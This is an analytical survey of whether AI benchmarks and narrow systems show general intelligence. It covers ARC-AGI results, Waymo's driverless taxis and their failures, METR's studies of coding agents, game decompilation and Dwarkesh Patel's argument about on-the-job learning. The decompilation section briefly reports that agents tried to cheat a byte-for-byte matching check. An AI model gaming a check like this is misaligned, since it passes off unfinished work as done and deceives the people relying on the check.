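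Small systems provide more direct evidence that the older puzzles don't require general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1. Training and answering took about four hours on one chip. The network can't hold a conversation or do anything else people would call general. It solved only about 17 percent of version 2. ARC Prize describes a network with just 7 million parameters that reached about 45 percent on version 1 and 8 percent on version 2.

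Specialized systems have since done much better on version 2. In the 2026 competition, four teams scored above 85 percent on its private puzzles. The best scored 91.25 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous year's winner. The winning programs could run without an internet connection, so they didn't rely on the largest commercial models. But they may have used general language models as a starting point, as the specialized translation systems did. A 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.7 percent on the public leaderboard.

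ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to limit the benefit of practice by making the private games unlike the public ones, but developers had still known the general format since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. It also reports that on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

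One Witness game used common mechanics, and Opus 5 stated its hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though the Witness results don't establish what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributed the higher ARC-AGI-3 score to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be right, since practice on many games may teach a way of exploring that works well unless the rules are too unfamiliar.

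### Easy questions that models still miss

A model that does well on abstract puzzles may still fail at much simpler tasks, such as seeing what is in a picture. Many picture-based tests can hide this failure because models can partly solve some questions from general knowledge of language or from the questions' wording. *HumanSightBench* (2026) concentrates on perception. Its 2,876 short questions are easy for people and cover tasks ranging from reading text in an image to visual tracking. Models showed consistent weaknesses on them.

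Answering the 85 questions in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) requires careful looking, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6 percent right, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 percent, although it had scored 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 a month earlier. One likely reason is that models can receive ARC puzzles as arrays of numbers, so they don't have to pick out the shapes in an image. Newer models may do better on the visual exam, but Fable 5's scores show that a model can be good at abstract puzzles and still be bad at seeing.

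### Two explanations of a beaten test

When a system passes a test of understanding, it may have gained the ability the designers meant to test, or the test may never have required that ability. Each case needs its own evidence. Some tests really are too easy, but people who conclude this from every success are showing the AI effect.

Most of the evidence suggests that passing the Winograd challenge in 2019 didn't require broad common sense. The successful models had trained on similar sentences, did worse on WinoGrande's filtered questions and often couldn't explain their answers. The small specialized networks show that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles don't require general intelligence, but they don't show how a large model solves them. Similarly, Deep Blue showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence, even though Kasparov used his to play it.

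Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence of a real gain in ability. The private games were new to it, it received no instructions, and it needed few moves. A system that had only memorized solutions could not have done this. How far the ability extends remains uncertain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, and the results for Opus 5 on Witness make this objection more plausible.

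One way to help decide between the two explanations is to change how a question looks while keeping what it requires. *WinoWhat* does this by rewording the WinoGrande sentences, and *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has inferred the rule of an ARC puzzle can also use it in closely related tasks. For example, someone who understands the rule that only the largest shape remains should be able to spot a grid that breaks it, as well as draw a correct answer. A model that has learned only to produce outputs may fail at the related task.

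Another test is to use tasks that the developers could not have prepared for. If Astra learned a general way of exploring unfamiliar systems, it should also do well on private games in a different format, and on problems that don't look like games, such as working out how an undocumented piece of laboratory equipment behaves. If it only learned habits that suit one kind of game, its advantage should shrink as the tasks become less like that game.

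The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model, identical except that one never sees ARC-style puzzles or games. If the copy without practice did nearly as well on ARC-AGI-3, practice could not explain the score. If it did much worse, much of the skill would have come from practice, which Chollet does not count as evidence of intelligence, and the developers could then measure how much the practiced copy had improved on other tasks. Only the companies that train the leading models can run this experiment at full scale.

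The sufficiency claim fails for these tests, since Fable 5 could solve most of ARC-AGI-2 but couldn't count regions in a picture. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't make that claim. It treats each version as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people. Under this approach, passing a test never shows that a system is an AGI, though failing one that people find easy shows that it isn't one yet. The foundation expects to write a new version when models catch up, and ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require inventing new ideas.

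## Self-driving cars

Lists of AI-complete tasks often include driving because a driver in an unfamiliar situation can't experiment and often has to work out what other people intend. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a player can press keys at random to find out how an unfamiliar game works.

Suppose a police officer at a junction waves at a line of cars while the light is red. A driver has to know that the officer overrides the light, and judge whether the officer is waving at her or at the van in the next lane. If a ball rolls into the road, she should slow down because a child may be chasing it, but a plastic bag of the same size calls for no such caution. Engineers could program a car to slow down for balls as a shortcut, but they can't anticipate every such case.

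### The long tail

Engineers call these cases the *long tail*. Each kind of event is so rare that a driver may never see it, but there are so many kinds that together they are common.

Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 77 years. Waymo runs a large driverless taxi service in the United States. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its cars were driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, so the fleet would encounter the same event about four times a week, or 200 times a year.

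Now suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, and each happens once in ten million miles. The fleet meets each kind once every two and a half weeks, but it meets a strange event of some kind every 10,000 miles, or 400 times a week. If engineers find and fix 100 of these kinds, 360 events a week remain. Bar-Hillel's warning about the last 20 percent of translation also applies to driving, where a mistake can kill someone.

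### How the service works

Each Waymo car scans its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software compares this data with a detailed map of lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights that the company made beforehand. It then predicts where each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian may go in the next few seconds, and chooses a path that allows for the likely movements. If a cyclist is approaching a parked truck, for example, the software should predict that she will swing out into the lane and leave room for her. It repeats this process many times a second.

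The industry classes the service as Level 4, meaning it needs no human driver within areas and conditions defined in advance. In November 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). It covered just over 210 square miles of the Los Angeles area but did not serve the international airport. California regulators must approve these limits. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with the state, records that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. Emergency officials in the state can order driverless cars to clear an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

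Within these limits, Waymo's service has grown quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

### What the remote staff do

When Waymo's software can't tell what is going on, it can send a question to a person in a remote assistance center. The company described this in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which was investigating the industry. In the simplest cases, the remote agent checks whether a car is empty or clean, and in harder ones suggests a path around an obstacle.

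The agents don't steer or brake, and they don't watch cars that haven't sent a request. They answer within seconds. The car's software stays in control in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. It can also reject the agent's advice. A senior team handles collisions and talks to the police. It can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had done so only in training.

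Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to say. Waymo said only that its requests for help per mile had fallen considerably.

The company disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, some 1,600 are moving at once, or 23 for each agent, so the agents can't be driving them all by remote control. But these figures don't show how often the agents help, because 70 people could handle a request every ten miles or every thousand. If there is a request every ten miles, people are still supplying judgment on almost every trip, since the average trip is about ten miles long.

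### Crash rates

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes over that distance with those of human drivers. The counts below are approximate and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
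| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The Waymo figures come mainly from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, which Waymo weights toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for "any injury" to account for them. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

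Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and peer-reviewed papers describe the methods. The human figures exclude freeways, and neither side's data include much snow. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The human figures also cover all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so they don't show how the cars compare with a skilled, attentive driver. Roughly one person dies per 80 million miles driven in the United States, so we would expect only about three deaths over this distance, too few to compare deaths alone.

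These limits cannot account for a difference as large as 3 against 58. On city streets in these places, the cars are much safer than the average driver. However, the table leaves out cases in which a car breaks a rule or blocks a street without hitting anyone, and many of Waymo's failures to understand a situation are of this kind.

### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. In 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The school district documented 19 violations, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, a student was crossing the street.

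Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and said that its cars now handled school buses better than people do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service but filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, covering 3,067 cars.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers approached a school bus in Austin from the opposite direction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from video. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still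 out.

The software correctly stopped the car and identified the question that had to be answered, but a person then answered it wrong. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so the case shows that the car failed to meet a standard of careful driving that many people don't meet either.

In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo said it had received no citations for such incidents since March.

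### A power cut and a school drop-off

Human help can also become slow when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as an all-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm this. Waymo later said that a surge of these requests had created a backlog. If 500 cars send a question at the same moment and each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 agents need almost two and a half minutes to reach the last car, and by then the waiting cars are blocking other traffic.

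HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo shut down the service, then began sending its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Drivers in the city already had that context because they could see that the whole neighborhood was dark.

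Another case resembles the ball in the road. In January 2026 a girl got out of a car in a line of traffic near a school in Santa Monica and ran across the street. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit her. Her injuries were minor. Waymo estimated that its car hit her at under 6 miles an hour and that an attentive person would have hit her at about 14. This compares only reactions after the girl came into view. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly before she appeared, since a line of cars outside a school in the morning suggests that children may be getting out.

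### Freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. The company stopped freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars. In a filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), Waymo told the regulator that the cars may have failed to recognize the construction zones or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

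Waymo resumed freeway rides in July after a software update. In early November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. In San Francisco, while the highway patrol held back traffic so workers could clear debris, a Waymo tried to get past until officers blocked it with their cars. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Later that month, it recalled about 4,500 cars because 11 had driven into closed freeway lanes since October 1.

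Roadworks make the stored map wrong overnight. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) notes that the car must then interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals, and that remote help may not be enough on fast roads. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels almost 480 feet in the five seconds an answer might take. If the software doesn't recognize that a lane is closed, nothing triggers a request for help. MYCIN's advice on cholera was brittle in the same way.

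Waymo usually responds to such failures by restricting the service until it has a better fix. According to SFist (2026), it suspended service in four cities during bad weather in May 2026, after cars had driven into floodwater. It later removed flood-prone roads from its service areas. Restrictions like these keep the cars away from part of the long tail of rare situations. But someone first has to know which conditions to exclude, and Waymo learned about several of them from failures on public roads.

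### Whether the system is still narrow

Early versions of Waymo's software learned mainly from driving data, but the company has more recently started using models first trained on much broader material. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental system based on Gemini that turns camera images into a planned path written as text. In December 2025 Waymo said that its driving software combined a fast component, which merges data from all the sensors, with a slower one trained using Gemini. The slower component is for rare situations that take general knowledge to interpret, such as a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be clear but a sensible driver would turn around.

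Waymo also uses broad models to produce practice material for its driving software. In February 2026 it announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a huge variety of video and generates interactive scenes. The simulator can produce situations that Waymo's cars have hardly ever recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

The finished system still only drives, so it is narrow by the definition used for the other cases. Part of its knowledge comes from a general model, as with the specialized translation systems that began as language models. But Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before general models were good enough to help much. So restricted city driving did not require a general model, although handling rare situations better may require one.

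### Forecasts

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers would struggle to do. They wrote that the turn involved so many factors that it was hard to imagine finding rules to reproduce what a driver does. Google's cars were making such turns within about six years, partly because the software learned from data, so engineers did not have to write all the rules.

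Optimists then made the opposite mistake of expecting self-driving cars too soon. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license at 16. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla did not open its first small service, in Austin, until 2025. By 2022 Musk was saying that self-driving had turned out to require solving real-world AI in general, which is close to the necessity claim. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated from Waymo's growth up to April 2025 and projected a million rides a week by early 2026. Waymo was providing about 400,000 a week that February.

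Both groups were thinking of a car that could go wherever a person could. Waymo still doesn't offer that, so its success doesn't refute the necessity claim for driving in general. The remaining failures, involving police, road crews and schools, are much like the ones that people who called driving AI-complete had in mind. But the difficulty claim was a poor guide for deciding whether to build a taxi service, because customers will pay for a service that covers only part of a city.

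Combining a narrow system with a restricted area and human help works well for taxis because the company can refuse a trip, and a car on a city street can usually stop and wait for help. This works much less well on a freeway, where waiting is dangerous, and it fails when the software doesn't detect that it needs help. The same conditions apply to other expert work. For example, a company that automates contract review can send the difficult contracts to a lawyer only if its software can tell which ones are difficult.

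## Software engineering

Software engineers, unlike drivers, can often check their work automatically before anyone depends on it. They do this with tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on an example and compare the result with the right answer. During training, a language model can attempt a programming problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass, which is a large part of why models became good at programming so quickly.

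Tests cover only the requirements that somebody thought to write down. In a programming contest those are all the requirements, because the problem states what the program receives, what it must produce and how fast it has to run. Someone who maintains a ten-year-old project also has to know why the code is the way it is, which customers depend on its oddities and what the other maintainers will put up with. (The proof that programming is AI-hard has little bearing on this kind of work.)

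### A change that passes every test

Suppose a company publishes billing software that other firms build into their own programs. A user reports that exporting the customer list crashes whenever a customer's birthday is blank. The cause is the function `read_date`, which turns text such as "3 May 2026" into a date and stops with an error if the text is blank. An agent (a model that acts over many steps and uses tools) changes `read_date` so that it returns "no date" for blank text. The agent also adds a test with a customer who has no birthday, which passes along with the 400 old tests.

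But the invoice form uses `read_date` too. Until now, leaving out the due date caused an error, so the clerk had to fill it in. After the change, the form accepts an invoice without a due date, and the program never sends a reminder for it because it never becomes overdue. Nobody had written a test for this, since the error had always prevented it. The right fix was to leave `read_date` alone and make the export skip blank birthdays.

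A careful agent could find the invoice form by searching the project for every use of `read_date`, but it couldn't find the programs other firms have built on the function, because they aren't in the project. The maintainer knows about those programs from an angry email sent three years ago.

### The 2025 trial

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested how much AI helped people who had this kind of knowledge. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 open-source developers with an average of five years' experience on the projects they worked on. The developers chose 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. One participant, Domenic, submitted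 19 tasks of up to two hours each, including updating code that interprets web addresses to match a change in the official standard.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterward, they still believed it had saved them 20 percent of their time. The size of the slowdown was quite uncertain, since the confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2 to 39 percent.

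Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the result. They thought it was probably due in part to unwritten knowledge about the projects, which the developers had and the AI tools lacked. A developer who knows that the invoice form depends on `read_date` can fix the export in a few minutes. Explaining the problem to a model, reading its plausible answer and finding the mistake may take longer.

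Such knowledge greatly affects how quickly people work, too. In METR's first study of task lengths, also from 2025, skilled programmers who were new to a project took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve its issues as its maintainers did. The newcomers had general intelligence but still needed time to learn the project.

METR worried that people would conclude from the trial that AI tools were not useful in general (METR, 2025). It had recently published evidence that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

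### The trial a year later

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The table shows the estimated effect of AI on task time, so a negative number means AI made developers faster.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
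| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

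Leaving even one task of this kind out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose nine of a developer's ten tasks each take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without it. AI then reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 percent. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't tell how much more. The developers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests that it helped more, although the developers in the first trial had also believed AI was making them faster.

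### What maintainers would accept

METR has also examined the code that agents write on their own. The study drew on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent succeeds on a problem if its solution passes the project's tests. In a real project, the solution would be a *pull request*, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or send back.

In 2025, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 larger tasks and found that none of the solutions that passed the tests was ready to merge. For a bigger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had merged all 47 at the time, but the maintainers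 accepted 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some rejected solutions were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, as in the billing example, or didn't fix the reported problem. Later Claude models produced fewer outright failures and more solutions whose only serious fault was poor style.

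The human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, so maintainers found much to object to even in small changes. But a newcomer's first pull request often comes back with comments from maintainers too, and a person would normally revise the work in response, whereas the agents had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

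Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that the issues and pull requests behind such benchmarks often came out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors, so the description of a problem may omit something the tests require. METR's maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests appeared to have rejected a valid fix.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, released by the software company Cognition in June 2026, scores models using criteria written by senior open-source maintainers. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, met the standard for merging on 13.4 percent of the hardest group of tasks. Those tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so the figure doesn't show how often maintainers would reject the model's everyday work.

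### How long a task agents can finish

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a person. If a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours, however quickly the model works.

METR's chart showed the time horizon doubling about every four months. If it was one to two hours in August 2025 and kept doubling at that rate, it would have reached 13 to 27 hours by November 2026. But the doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending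 it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

By January 2026, METR (2026) had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. One of the open-ended tasks was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

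OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. By these estimates, the tasks agents can complete on their own are much shorter than the trend would suggest.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

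In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real work. Tasks with automatic scoring tend to be tidier than ordinary work, and Naam expects the gap to keep growing. OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents' time horizon in October was at most a few hours. But the agents were improving rapidly, and did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

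The two sets of figures may also disagree less than they seem to. METR's human times mostly come from skilled people who are new to the task, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code. If a newcomer needs 5 to 18 times as long as an insider, work that takes the researcher three hours could take the newcomer 15 to 54. An agent with a 20-hour time horizon by METR's measure could then have a horizon of only a few hours inside a company. On this reading, agents perform about as well as a very good programmer who has just started a new job.

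### Rebuilding old video games

Agents do much better on some far larger projects. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code that a computer can run, and players of a game normally get only the machine code. Decompilation works backward from machine code to source code that people can read and change. In *matching decompilation*, as GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* explains, the new source code must compile to machine code that is byte-for-byte identical to the original.

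This used to take volunteers years for many games. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, Luke Street, who ran decomp.dev, a site that tracked the projects' progress, noticed early in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seemed familiar with the volunteers' tools without being told about them. He concluded that their developers had trained them on this kind of work. The models' output still needed a lot of cleaning up and cost too much. Later models, especially GPT-6 Astra, worked for longer at lower cost and were very good at trying variations of a piece of code until one matched.

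An agent rewriting a game from its machine code doesn't need to know the reasons for the millions of decisions its developers made, even though those decisions drew on knowledge of the players, the story and the limits of the console. If a character jumps 14 pixels high, the machine code contains the number 14, and the new code has to produce the same number. The agent can also work on one function at a time and immediately check whether it matches the original. This turns a project that would take a person years into thousands of short tasks, each with a complete specification and a perfect checker.

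The checker is perfect only for the machine code, which usually doesn't preserve the names programmers chose. `health = health - damage` and `a = a - b` can compile to the same bytes, but a reader can tell what the code is for only from the first. A December 2025 post on Simon Willison's blog explains that a good match should also look like something a programmer of the period could plausibly have written. Tom's Hardware reports that models working without guidance often produce code that matches but doesn't look like the original developers' work. In a project on the game Modern Warfare 2, agents tried to cheat the byte-for-byte check until Maurice Heumann, the programmer in charge, adapted his methods.

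Readable code matters because people want to modify it. Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* describes a decompiled version of Animal Crossing that lets players use its calendar past 2030. Whoever makes such a change has to find the code that handles dates and know what else depends on it. Street announced in October that he was closing the site's public index. In the statement quoted in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*, he complained that people were using AI to make quick PC versions without understanding how the games worked. He still thought AI could speed up decompilation considerably if people guided it and reviewed its code.

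An agent can help rebuild an entire game from its machine code, which fully specifies how the game should behave, and still get a small repair to a billing program wrong because the program's tests don't fully specify what it should do.

### Learning on the job

Anyone who has worked on the billing program for six months would probably know about the invoice form. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) generalized from this kind of experience, arguing that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practice, and less because of their raw intelligence. Language models lack this *continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job after the main training ends.

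Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors also made mistakes at first, but they noticed what his audience liked and became extremely good. With a model, he could only write longer instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has to play Charlie Parker without ever having practiced.

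Patel's version of the bottleneck argument, unlike Bar-Hillel's, concerns facts and habits particular to one workplace. No amount of public text contains them, so Patel's version is harder to answer. It is also more specific, because Patel attributes the bottleneck to the lack of a single ability rather than of general intelligence as a whole.

From this, Patel drew a moderate form of the difficulty claim. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job through doing it, as easily as a person does. If AI progress stopped in 2025, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He also came close to the sufficiency claim, because he thought a model whose copies could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned might soon amount to a superintelligence.

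### Longer context, notes and further training

One reply is that a model can learn within its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once. Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, places this kind of learning between people's short-term and long-term learning. Patel's experience of writing an essay with a model is evidence for it. The model's first suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he rewrote several paragraphs and showed it the results. It lost this understanding of his taste when the session ended.

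A longer window would delay the loss but require much more computation. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), Patel objected that the standard design compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion makes the text 500 times longer and requires 500² = 250,000 times as many comparisons.

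But a worker's context may be much smaller than a billion tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 120,000 words a day, or 15 million in six months of 125 working days. That is about 20 million tokens, ten times the 2 million in Patel's example, and would take 100 times as many comparisons. This is a lot of computation, but much less absurd than what a billion tokens would require. The estimate leaves out everything else a worker sees and hears, and a model could have all that text in its context without having learned a skill from it.

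Agents can also keep written notes. Patel doubted that a summary could preserve what someone has learned from practice. The coding agent Claude Code periodically condenses a long session into a summary, and he said it would then often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its notes.

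But Astra still scored well with notes alone, and written notes are better suited to software than to the saxophone. A one-line comment above `read_date`, saying that invoices rely on the error, would have prevented the mistake in the billing program. Notes also remain useful when a company replaces one model with another. However, it is hard to know what to write down before it matters. The models that Zouhar and colleagues tested on hard translations had similar trouble identifying what mattered.

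The third reply is that developers can train a model further on the work it does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Patel's essay that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that led to good results, works in much the same way. Greenblatt thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn from, but that both were improving. He also thought a simple training run would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks. Another commenter, who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expected companies to begin with weekly and then daily rounds of training on data from real jobs.

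Decompilation is fairly good evidence that further training works, if Street is right that developers trained their models on it. Within a year, the models went from producing expensive code that needed a lot of repair to doing much of the work. But the developers had a perfect checker and could train one model for everybody. An employer who wants an agent to learn one office's habits has neither advantage. Patel (2025) objected in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies wouldn't need to train so many skills into their models beforehand if they were close to building a system that learned as people do.

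Greenblatt's comment also raised a more basic objection, that for most useful tasks AI was limited by something other than its inability to learn on the job. Software agents in mid-2025 couldn't match a person given three hours, and he thought they failed mainly because they got confused. Later gains support him. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October 2026, even though nobody had announced a solution to continual learning.

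### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gave a much shorter timeline. At the start of the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason was progress in mathematics. Models that could barely do high-school competition problems in 2024 had solved a Millennium Prize problem by the autumn of 2026, without showing much ability to ask deep questions or invent new fields. He thought this mattered even more for AI research, where companies care mainly about whether a change improves a model, which they can often measure. He also cited evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI.

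Patel maintained his argument about context in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that models were still worse than people at almost everything, that they were still less productive because they lacked some learning abilities, and that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. But he now thought that AI systems that are good at AI research, a field with many automatic checks, could discover how to make models that learn on the job. He therefore kept a form of the necessity claim but gave up much of the difficulty claim.

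Others doubt that skill at well-defined engineering will carry over in this way. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. This would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the models themselves dramatically different. In a reply that Patel discussed, Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat on. Patel answered that good general measures already exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

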